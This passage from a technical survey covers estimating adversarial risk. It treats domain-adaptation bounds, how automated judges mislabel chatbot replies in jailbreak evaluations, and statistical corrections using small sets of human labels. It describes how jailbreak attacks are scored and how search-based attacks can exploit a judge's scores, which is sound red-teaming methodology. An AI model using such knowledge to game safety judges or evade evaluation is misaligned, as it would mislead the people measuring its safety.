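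Lee and colleagues' estimate has an average error of 3.33 points, much smaller than the 15-point gap of the critic's bound, although the two studies used different shifts. But the estimate can be too high or too low, so adding it to a certified limit on instability does not give an upper bound on adversarial risk.

### Bounds on adversarial risk in domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the training of a model for a target population without target labels. Some of its theory bounds adversarial risk directly. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, extend the 2010 theory to any perturbation set for two-class problems:

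target adversarial risk ≤ source error + max [ divergence + 2γ ] + sampling term.

The maximum runs over all permitted perturbations of the target inputs. The divergence measures how well pairs of classifiers from the family can separate the source from the perturbed target. The term γ is the lowest combined error a single classifier in the family could reach on both, so computing it requires target labels.

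For training, Wang and colleagues replace γ with the current model's combined error and use pseudo-labels for the target part. This makes sense as an objective but not as a figure to report, because the right-hand side now contains twice the model's error on the perturbed target inputs. Even with true labels, the bound would be at least twice the adversarial risk measured on the sample.

Removing the pseudo-label term lowered accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255 from 98.2% to 81.2% for a model adapted from house numbers to handwritten digits, and from 79.5% to 60.6% for one adapted from photographs to sketches. The training settings were chosen with a small labelled target set, so these results relied on some target labels.

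*Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* describes its theory as the first of its kind, although Wang and colleagues' bound is earlier. It introduces a teacher t, an ordinary adapted model that need not be robust, and bounds the sum of clean and adversarial risk. The adversarial part is

target adversarial risk ≤ P( f(x′) ≠ t(x) for some x′ in B(x) ) + clean risk of t.

Only the second term needs labels, but an attack again gives only a lower bound on the first. The overall bound also cannot be smaller than the second term. On Office-31, a collection of photographs of office objects, one of the teachers had an average clean risk of 11.8%, so the bound would be at least 11.8% even if f always agreed with that teacher.

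An evaluator could use a critic to bound the teacher's clean risk. However, the teacher was trained with CDAN, a domain-adversarial method, and Rosenfeld and Garg's bound from logits held in only 75% of cases for such methods. When the critic used the full features instead, the bound held in every such case but exceeded the true error by 19 points on average.

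## Automated judges as labels for language model outputs

Nobody can label a language model's reply in advance, because the reply doesn't exist until the model writes it. A test photograph, by contrast, has a true label before anyone runs the classifier, even if the evaluator doesn't know it. When a tester uses an attack to try to make a chatbot answer a harmful request that it should refuse, the chatbot may refuse, comply or go off topic, and whether the attack worked depends on that reply. Each new attack or model produces replies that nobody has rated.

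Instability is a poor sign of harm in a chatbot's replies, because almost any change to a request alters the wording of the reply, and most altered replies are harmless. Evaluators have to assess what each reply contains, but large tests produce too many replies for people to read. They therefore use a judge, a second model that receives the request and the reply and decides whether the reply is harmful.

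### Attack success rate and the judge's errors

The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge accepts a reply as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts requests, not attacks. A request often counts as a success if any of its replies is accepted, so the rate depends on the number of tries. They discuss a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 replies per request and another scored 31% with one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

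A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it rejects. With one reply per request and a true success rate α, the expected result is

observed rate = sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α).

Suppose the true rate of harmful replies is 10%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Of 1,000 replies, 100 are harmful, and the judge labels 90 of them as harmful. It also labels 180 of the 900 harmless replies as harmful. The observed rate is therefore 27%, and two thirds of the reported successes are false. If the model never complied, the observed rate would still be 20%. At high true rates, the observed rate is too low because missed successes outnumber false ones. A true rate of 90% would appear as 83%.

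Two judges with the same accuracy can give different rates, and so can one judge on two models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right on 80% of each model's replies, but the judge's expected rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first model's replies, and 0.9 and 0.7 on the second's. Someone who saw only the two rates would conclude that the second model was less safe.

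### Searches that keep what the judge accepts

Unlike a changed prediction from a classifier, a judge's acceptance does not prove that an attack succeeded, so more tries can make the estimate worse. The judge from the example has a specificity of 0.8. If its mistakes are independent, it wrongly accepts at least one of ten harmless replies with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For a model that always complies with 10% of requests and never with the others, ten tries per request therefore give an observed rate of about 90%, although the true rate is 10%. Even with a specificity of 0.99, 63% of the requests that the model always refuses would count as successes after 100 tries.

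In practice, a judge's mistakes are not independent, since some requests lead to more of them than others. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports an audit in which almost all the accepted replies to the 20 hardest requests were false successes. The judge falsely accepted about 1.4% of the replies to those requests, a rate that gives a 76% chance of at least one false success in 100 replies. Reported successes are therefore least trustworthy on the most resistant requests.

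The judge's scores can also guide the search. The search then favours whatever the judge scores highly, including harmless text that the judge misclassifies as harmful. It also discards harmful replies that the judge wrongly rejects, and may never find others that the model would have given. The measured rate can therefore be too high or too low, and it is not a lower bound on the true risk.

### Human ratings of replies produced under attack

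Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues published a large test of judges on such replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026). They drew 100 of the 400 test requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and applied five attacks to four models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. One of the attacks was to send the original request repeatedly.

A judge called StrongREJECT first scored every reply from 0 to 1. People rated only the replies that scored above 0.5, because most of the others were refusals and rating them would have used up the budget. Raters saw the original request and the reply, and rated the model's compliance from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Replies rated 3 (partial compliance with caveats) or higher counted as harmful. Raters did not assess whether the information was correct, so instructions that would fail in practice could still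 count. The researchers rated 2,370 replies themselves and obtained 4,272 more ratings through the labelling service Labelbox, whose raters first had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers checked 90 of these assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

StrongREJECT had accepted all 6,642 replies as harmful, but the human raters found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside this count, apparently because two percentages were swapped.) StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about nearly four in five replies, even though the raters' standard was lenient.

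Schwinn and colleagues then ran four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, chosen so that half were harmful for every pairing of attack and model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption. Schwinn and colleagues trace the failures to three differences between these replies and the ones on which developers usually validate judges:

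- Attacks can produce distorted text that looks unlike an ordinary harmful reply.
- Each victim model, the model under attack, has its own style, and the judge may have been accurate only on another model's style.
- Some content is harder to judge, for example subtle propaganda compared with explicit violence.

When the models received the original requests, HarmBench's own classifier was right on 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Accuracy also varied widely from one request to another.

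A stricter threshold could fix a judge that ranks replies well but labels too many of them harmful. To test how well judges rank replies, Schwinn and colleagues computed the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so no threshold would separate harmful from harmless replies well. The lowest value was for an attack that uses a judge's scores to guide its search.

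Judge errors can greatly change published rankings. In one comparison, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of replies the judge labelled harmful that people also found harmful. This moved the top-ranked attack to last place. That attack samples up to 10,000 replies per request and keeps the one that a judge scores as most harmful.

### The proposed remedies

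This multiplication is one of their remedies. In the example with an observed rate of 27%, it gives 9%, slightly below the true 10%, because it removes false successes but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. A sample of human ratings can support a fuller correction.

They also advise collecting several accepted replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of accepted replies are truly harmful and the errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is harmful. But that is an average over requests. Where the model never complies, every accepted reply is a false positive, and collecting more makes the wrong conclusion look better supported unless a person reads some of them.

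The proposal also includes two new datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the judges did best, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. Some of this gain probably comes from choosing and scoring the requests with the same ratings. A success rate on ReliableBench also covers only harms that are easy to judge. JudgeStressTest, meant for testing new judges, contains 971 replies that at most one judge classified correctly.

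### Studies in which judges did well

Other researchers have compared judges with human ratings and found much better agreement. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of replies to attacks. The best, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, run on a newer model, reached 89.5% and 93.0%. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 92 of 100 replies. Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges that Schwinn and colleagues tested, agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026). All five of its mistakes were false successes.

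Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested automated judges on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set. The HarmBench classifier found nearly all the harmful replies, while three small general-purpose models, given a short instruction to act as judges, missed between 35% and 94% of them. Gao did not tune the instruction, so better wording might have helped.

Readers can work out from the published figures how many replies each judge accepted. The rows for Mu use the second dataset, which contains no refusals.

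| Study | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful according to people | Harmful according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu | JADES | 92% | 96% | 22% | 23% |
| Mu | JailbreakBench's judge | 75% | 88% | 22% | 26% |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* | GPT-4 | 87% | 95% | 38% | 36% |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* | Keyword matching | 87% | 47% | 38% | 66% |
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 45% | 53% |
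| Gao | Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 45% | 36% |
| Gao | Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% | 45% | 8% |

Keyword matching counts any reply that lacks a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the reply is nonsense. JailbreakBench's judge comes within four points of the human-labelled success rate, although about a third of the replies it counted as successes were harmless, because the successes it missed offset many of its false positives. How far these errors offset each other depends on the true rate. GPT-4's estimate was only two points too low on a sample where 38% of replies were harmful, but with the same sensitivity and specificity and a true rate of 5%, its estimate would be 8.9%. A judge that looks adequate on a balanced sample can therefore be too inaccurate for a well-defended model, where the true rate is low.

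### Why the results differ

The HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of Gao's replies and 88% of Mu's first set, but near chance in Schwinn and colleagues' test. Much of the difference probably comes from their use of StrongREJECT as a filter. Suppose 9,000 replies are harmless and the filter wrongly accepts 1,800 of them as harmful. A second judge correctly rejects the other 7,200 but accepts half of the 1,800. Its specificity is 90% on all the harmless replies but 50% on those that passed the filter. The "coin flip" result therefore applies to replies that another judge had already accepted, and is consistent with 90% accuracy on an unfiltered sample.

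For an attack that keeps whatever a judge accepts, the relevant replies are the ones the judge accepted. Mu's results show that judges can do well on replies that are not refusals, but not that they still do well on replies selected this way. Mu also notes that both datasets come from research teams that proposed one of the six judges, so the teams' ideas of success may have shaped both the ratings and the judge. Later work has mostly built on the coin-flip result. For example, *The Great Pretender* (2026) accepts it and also studies how much a judge's verdicts vary by chance.

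Schwinn and colleagues have no human ratings for replies that StrongREJECT rejected, so their data can't show how much harm it missed. Other studies suggest that judges can miss a lot. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues changed the style of replies while leaving them just as harmful, which raised a judge's rate of missed harm by up to 24 percentage points. Gao added harmless text around replies that the judges had correctly accepted as harmful. For the general-purpose models, this reversed at least one verdict on 57% to 100% of the replies, compared with 3.4% for the HarmBench classifier. Two people then examined 80 of the reversed cases and, after settling five disagreements, found the harmful content intact in every one. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a model's style of reply rather than its safety.

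### Comparing judges with each other

An evaluator without human ratings can run several judges on the same replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight attacks on three models. One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to keyword matching, 94 according to a trained classifier and 4 according to a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first by the first two methods and last by the third. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 merely restated the request. On another attack, however, the Qwen3 judge was more lenient than the classifier, accepting 56 cases when the classifier accepted none.

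Disagreement between judges sets a minimum on their errors, because two opposite verdicts on the same reply can't both be right. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that pairs of recent models agreed on 63% to 88% of identical items. If two judges agree on 63% of items, one of them is wrong on each of the other 37%, so at least one judge has an error rate of 18.5% or more.

Agreement among judges does not limit how often they can be wrong. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. They also tested each judge on the replies that all the others had misjudged. If the judges erred independently, each one's accuracy on these replies would have been about the same as elsewhere, but for three of the judges it fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. A majority vote would repeat the many mistakes that the judges share.

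## Correcting an estimate with a few true labels

When automated judges or models that supply pseudo-labels all make the same mistake, comparing them with each other cannot reveal it, but even a small random sample of true labels can. That sample alone would give an imprecise estimate of adversarial risk. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) instead uses the sample to correct an automatic estimate made on many more inputs.

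### The prediction-powered estimator

For each input x, let e(x) be 1 if x counts as an adversarial error and 0 if it doesn't. In practice x counts if an attack changes the model's prediction or if the prediction on x is wrong, so finding e(x) can take a label. Let a(x) be a guess at e(x) that takes no label, such as the attack's outcome: 1 if the attack changed the prediction and 0 if it failed. Suppose L inputs have labels and U others do not. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the estimator as

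(λ/U) · Σ a(x) over the unlabelled inputs + (1/L) · Σ [ e(x) − λ·a(x) ] over the labelled inputs.

The tuning weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the labelled inputs. At λ = 1, it is the automatic estimate plus that estimate's average error on the labelled inputs.

For any fixed λ, the estimator is unbiased. The expected value of the sum over unlabelled inputs is λ times the mean of a, and that of the sum over labelled inputs is the mean of e minus λ times the mean of a. The two terms in a cancel and leave the mean of e, which is the risk. This holds even if the guesses are poor, because they enter both sums, but the labelled and unlabelled inputs must be random draws from the same population.

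Poor guesses do make the estimate less precise. If a(x) were a coin toss, an evaluator with 200 labels and λ = 1 would have a standard error of 5.0 percentage points in the worked example, where the labels alone give 3.5. The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = Cov(e, a) / [ (1 + L/U) · Var(a) ],

which is zero for a coin toss. With this weight and a large unlabelled pool, the variance falls by a share equal to the squared correlation between e and a. Gao and colleagues read that share as the fraction of human labels the guesses save at equal precision. A guess that is usually the reverse of the truth also saves labels, since λ can be negative.

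Gao and colleagues mainly want to compare two systems. The estimator works for this if e and a are the differences between the two systems' scores on the same input. On six collections of machine translations, scoring both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using separate inputs for each. Someone comparing two classifiers could likewise attack both on the same pictures and label one shared sample.

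### Two hundred labels in the worked example

Suppose the evaluator has attacked all 10,000 inputs, found all 5,500 unstable ones, and can obtain 200 labels. The evaluator wants to estimate the adversarial risk on the 10,000 inputs, whose true value is 58.6%.

One option is to label 200 random inputs and report the share that count as errors. Each input counts with probability 0.586, so the standard error is

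√( 0.586 × 0.414 / 200 ) = 3.5 percentage points.

The prediction-powered estimate with λ = 1 uses the same 200 labels. Because the attack has run on every input, the average of a over the whole pool is exactly 55%, and only the correction is uncertain. The difference e − a is 1 on a stably wrong point and 0 everywhere else. Such points make up 3.6% of the pool, about 7 of the 200, and the standard error is

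√( 0.036 × 0.964 / 200 ) = 1.3 percentage points.

Tuning λ would hardly help here. The best weight is 0.92, which lowers the standard error from 1.32 to 1.29 points. The squared correlation between e and a is 0.86, so using the attack results reduces the number of labels needed for a given standard error by about 86%.

About 110 of the 200 random labels fall on points that the attack has already broken, and those points count as errors whatever their labels turn out to be. The evaluator does better to label only survivors, the points on which the attack failed. The model is wrong on 8% of the 4,500 survivors, so 200 random survivors should include about 16 errors. The estimate is 55% plus 45% of the observed error rate, with a standard error of

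0.45 × √( 0.08 × 0.92 / 200 ) = 0.9 percentage points.

The 95% intervals are therefore about 6.8 points either way for random labels alone, 2.6 for the prediction-powered estimate and 1.7 for labelled survivors. If the evaluator wants the risk for the population the 10,000 inputs came from, the standard errors of the last two estimates rise to 1.4 and 1.0 points, because the attack's success rate then also varies by chance.

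All three methods estimate the risk that the attack measures. Suppose the attack breaks only 5,000 of the 5,500 unstable inputs, and the 500 it misses are typical of the rest. The model misclassifies about 113 of those 500, and the labels would reveal these errors. The other 387 are classified correctly, so they look robust. All three estimates then centre on 54.7% instead of 58.6%, so only the lower end of the interval is a safe limit for adversarial risk, as with attack success alone.

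If the evaluator has certificates, labels can also give an upper limit on adversarial risk. Every adversarial error is either an uncertified point or a certified point with a wrong prediction. Suppose 60.5% of the inputs are uncertified, and a labelled sample shows that the model is wrong on 8% of the certified ones, or 3.2% of all inputs. Adversarial risk is then at most 60.5% + 3.2% = 63.7%, give or take about 1.5 points of sampling error. Unlike the critic's bound, this limit needs no assumption about how labels in a new population relate to the old ones.

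### When labels are very scarce

Evaluators often use PPI++, a variant that fits λ to the labelled sample. With enough labels, it is at least as precise as using the labels alone. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that this guarantee can fail when labels are few. Using more than 50,000 language-model answers that people had marked as refusals or non-refusals, they estimated refusal rates from small labelled samples and 1,000 unlabelled answers. Compared with using the labels alone, PPI++ cut the average error by roughly 30% for some models but raised it by up to 20% for others.

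Eyre and Madras blame the fitted weight, λ. It is a covariance divided by the variance of the guesses, and a covariance estimated from a few labels is noisy. If the guesses hardly vary, the division magnifies the noise. Fitting λ to the same labels that supply the correction can also introduce a bias, because λ is no longer fixed in advance. They propose adding a constant to the denominator, as ridge regression does, which pulls λ towards zero. Another of their estimators replaces λ·a(x) with a fitted S-shaped curve. Where PPI++ did worst, both estimators had about 10% less error than the labels alone.

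In the worked example, an evaluator can avoid the problem by setting λ = 1 before seeing any labels, since the attack's outcome is known to be a good guess. With only 20 labelled survivors, however, there is a 19% chance that none is wrong, and the usual formula would then give a risk of 55% with a standard error of zero. An exact binomial limit is safer. After 0 errors in 20, the error rate among survivors could be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence, which would add 6.3 points to the risk.

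Setting λ = 1 is riskier with an unreliable judge, as Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) point out in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*. Their method tests whether a model's risk is below a chosen limit, and it learns the weight as the labels come in. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of wealth and bets on each labelled observation that the risk is below the limit. If the risk is actually above the limit, the expected wealth never exceeds one unit, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however many labels are used. The evaluator accepts the model if the wealth reaches 20 units. The method divides each bet among several weights between 0 and 1, giving a larger share to those that have earned more so far. In a simulation, the favoured weight settled near 0.9 for a judge that was right 99% of the time, near 0.5 for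 one right 90% of the time, and near 0 for one right 70% of the time. Park and colleagues also prove that, for strict enough error limits, the method needs no more labels on average than testing with labels alone or with λ = 1.

### Several predictors with different costs

An evaluator may have several predictors to choose from, such as a small judge and a large one. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method for dividing a budget among them. The method estimates from the labelled sample how the predictors vary with the truth and with each other. It then uses an optimiser to set how many inputs each combination of predictors scores, and with what weights.

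They tested it with 250 labels on three tasks. One was to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, using two Gemini models as judges. The larger judge's verdicts correlated no better with human preferences than the smaller one's, so using the larger judge alone was a poor choice at every budget. On a task about mistakes in mathematical solutions, a judge that reasoned for longer was more accurate but not generally less biased. The new method had lower error than every alternative at all budgets tested. On the third task, its 95% intervals covered the true value about 1 point less often than they should at large budgets, but this shortfall disappeared with 1,000 labels.

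The same idea can save attacks as well as labels. Suppose a cheap attack breaks 4,500 of the 10,000 inputs, and an expensive one breaks those and 1,000 more. The evaluator runs the cheap attack on everything, the expensive one on 1,000 random inputs to estimate what the cheap attack misses, and both on 200 further inputs with labels. With all weights equal to 1, the estimate averages

45% + 10% + 3.6% = 58.6%,

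and its standard error is √( 0.1 × 0.9/1,000 + 0.036 × 0.964/200 ) = 1.6 points. That is slightly worse than the 1.3 points from attacking everything with the expensive method, but it takes 1,200 expensive runs instead of 10,000.

### Labelling where the guess is likely to be wrong

Labelling survivors is a simple case of active sampling, in which each input has its own probability π(x) of receiving a label. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use the estimator

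(1/n) · Σ [ a(x) + ( e(x) − a(x) ) · ξ(x)/π(x) ],

where the sum runs over all n inputs and ξ(x) is 1 if x received a label and 0 otherwise. An input with a 1-in-50 chance of being chosen counts fifty times when it is chosen. On average ξ/π equals 1, so the correction is unbiased. The best rule makes π(x) proportional to the typical size of the guess's error at x. Points that the attack has broken have no error at all, so they need no labels.

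A second model can help the evaluator choose which survivors to label. The independent labeller from the earlier example, which is wrong on 10% of stable points, disagrees with the classifier on 770 of the 4,500 survivors. The classifier is wrong on 356 of these, but on only 4 of the other 3,730, where the two models agree. If the evaluator labels 150 random points where the models disagree and 50 where they agree, and weights each group by its size, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. This is less than half the standard error from labelling 200 random survivors.

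This gain depends on the labeller's mistakes being independent of the classifier's. The other labeller in that example was equally accurate but repeated 300 of the classifier's 360 mistakes. It disagrees with the classifier on only 210 survivors, and the 300 shared errors are among the 4,290 on which the models agree. With the same 150 and 50 labels, each error found in the larger group adds 0.9 points to the estimate, and the standard error is 1.5 points, which is higher than if the 200 labels had gone to survivors chosen at random.

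Li and colleagues found this weakness in real data. When they trained a predictor of political approval on few survey answers, choosing people by the predictor's uncertainty gave noisier results than choosing them at random. Language models that are overconfident in wrong answers cause the same problem, because those answers are then very unlikely to be checked.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to mix active with uniform sampling. They use a first batch of labels to estimate how large the predictor's errors are and where they occur. The method then picks the mixture with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for a limited amount of error in that estimate. With enough data, the result should be no worse than either pure strategy. In tests on surveys and three text-labelling tasks, it was essentially never worse than either and sometimes clearly better than both. They caution that a badly chosen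 allowance for error can push the sampling too close to uniform or too far from it.

### Correcting a judge's rate

For a language model's replies, an evaluator can also correct the judge's overall rate instead of checking individual verdicts. Rearranging the earlier equation for the observed rate gives

true rate = ( observed rate + specificity − 1 ) / ( sensitivity + specificity − 1 ).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, an observed rate of 27% becomes 0.07/0.7 = 10%, the correct value in the earlier example.

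The correction fails if an attack changes the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the evaluator measured a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 on ordinary replies, but the attack produces strange text on which specificity is only 0.5. If the true rate is 10%, the judge flags 54% of replies, and the formula gives 48.6%. If the attack instead lowers only sensitivity, to 0.5, the judge flags 23% and the formula gives 4.3%. Both results are plausible, so the evaluator can't spot the error from the estimate alone. A small denominator also magnifies errors in the observed rate. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the denominator is 0.1, so each percentage point of error in the observed rate becomes 10 points in the estimate.

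To avoid this, people have to rate replies that come from the same attack on the same model, including replies that the judge rejected. The evaluator could use these ratings to measure sensitivity and specificity again, but 200 random replies with a true rate of 10% contain only about 20 harmful ones, too few to measure sensitivity well. The prediction-powered estimator uses the ratings directly and stays unbiased whatever the judge's error rates under attack, but it may not be much more precise than the ratings alone. On their own, 200 ratings give a standard error of 2.1 points. Adding the original judge's verdicts on a very large number of unrated replies raises this to 2.8 points with λ = 1, because the judge's many false successes add noise, and lowers it to 1.9 points with the best weight, λ = 0.32. An attack on a classifier improves precision far more, because it produces no false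 successes.

### Choosing labels to train a robust model

Developers also choose points to label to improve a model, which is called active learning. They train the model on a few labelled inputs, use a rule called an acquisition function to pick the next batch from the unlabelled pool, label that batch, retrain and repeat. In *Robust Active Learning*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) combined active learning with adversarial training. They compared 11 acquisition functions on four image datasets and trained 15,105 networks in all.

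Most of the functions select inputs on which the model is uncertain. Some use the entropy of the class probabilities, the highest probability, or the gap between the top two. Others measure how much the prediction varies when the network randomly switches off some of its units, or the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Core-set instead picks inputs far from those already labelled. Random choice was the baseline.

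With ordinary training, every function produced models with at most 0.20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy, but random choice beat all ten alternatives in every setting at the end of the process. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. VGG16, ResNet18 and PreActResNet18 are network designs, and DRE is a new function that Guo and colleagues propose.

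| Dataset and network | Labels used | Random | Best of the other ten | DRE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 of 60,000 | 63.85 | 56.55 | 67.69 | 76.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 6,000 of 60,000 | 31.90 | 28.51 | 33.79 | 34.06 |
| SVHN | 10,000 of 50,000 | 28.17 | 25.32 | 29.81 | 35.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 25,000 of 50,000 | 35.70 | 35.48 | 35.31 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 25,000 of 50,000 | 37.38 | 36.91 | 38.66 | 42.65 |
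| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | 25,000 of 50,000 | 36.75 | 34.83 | 37.86 | 42.65 |

The ranking by clean accuracy was different. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the function that looks for small successful perturbations reached 81.07%, compared with 75.29% for random choice.

Guo and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to unrepresentative selections. At each stage, they measured how much the entropy of the chosen inputs differed from the whole pool's. On SVHN, selection functions with a larger difference tended to produce less robust models, with an average correlation of −0.65. DRE therefore sorts the pool into 50 entropy bands and draws at random from each, so that the selection has the same mix of easy and hard inputs as the pool. It beat random choice in five of the six settings, by 1.1 to 3.8 points.

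A correlation across 11 functions doesn't prove that unrepresentative selection causes the loss. The published settings list a training radius of 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, almost ten times the radius of 8/255 used for testing. If that is not a misprint, the rankings might differ under more usual training. Later work by Ghosh and colleagues on pseudo-labels is evidence against this explanation, since they kept nearly all of a model's robustness while choosing mainly inputs near the decision boundary. But they added their selected inputs to an existing labelled set, whereas Guo and colleagues' functions chose almost all the training data, so the two results may be compatible.

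### Reweighting chosen points

Labels that a developer chose for training make a poor sample for estimating risk. In the active-sampling example with the independent labeller, the classifier is wrong on about 35% of the 200 labelled survivors but on only 8% of all survivors. Weighting corrects the estimate by counting each label from the disagreement group as 770/150, or about 5, survivors and each label from the agreement group as 3,730/50, or about 75. The weighted total averages 360 errors, the correct number.

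Most acquisition functions don't allow this repair, because they rank the pool and take the top points. Suppose a developer labels the 200 survivors with the highest entropy and finds 80 errors. The other 4,300 had no chance of selection, so no weight can make the labelled points represent them. Without further assumptions, any number of the 4,300 could be errors, so the adversarial risk could be anywhere from 55.8% to 98.8%. To use the labels for estimation, the developer has to give every point that might be an error some chance of selection and record that chance. DRE draws points at random within bands, so its labels could be weighted this way. Even then, the labels can't be used to test a model that has trained on them, because it will probably do better on those points than on new ones.

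In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) show that weights can also correct for moving the inputs. They shift test images by a few pixels until the model misclassifies them, then weight each error by the shifted image's probability before the attack divided by its probability after. Suppose three images are equally likely, and the attack moves two that the model classifies correctly onto a third that it already gets wrong. The third now has three times its original probability, so its error gets a weight of 1/3. The weighted error rate is an unbiased estimate of clean risk, provided the model was not fitted to the test images. A large gap between it and the ordinary test error therefore suggests overfitting. For two ImageNet models, the method detected overfitting to the training images but none to the test images.

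Those weights remove the effect of the attack, so they would be wrong for adversarial risk. Adversarial risk counts each original input once, wherever the attack moves it, and the evaluator needs weights only to account for how the original inputs were chosen.
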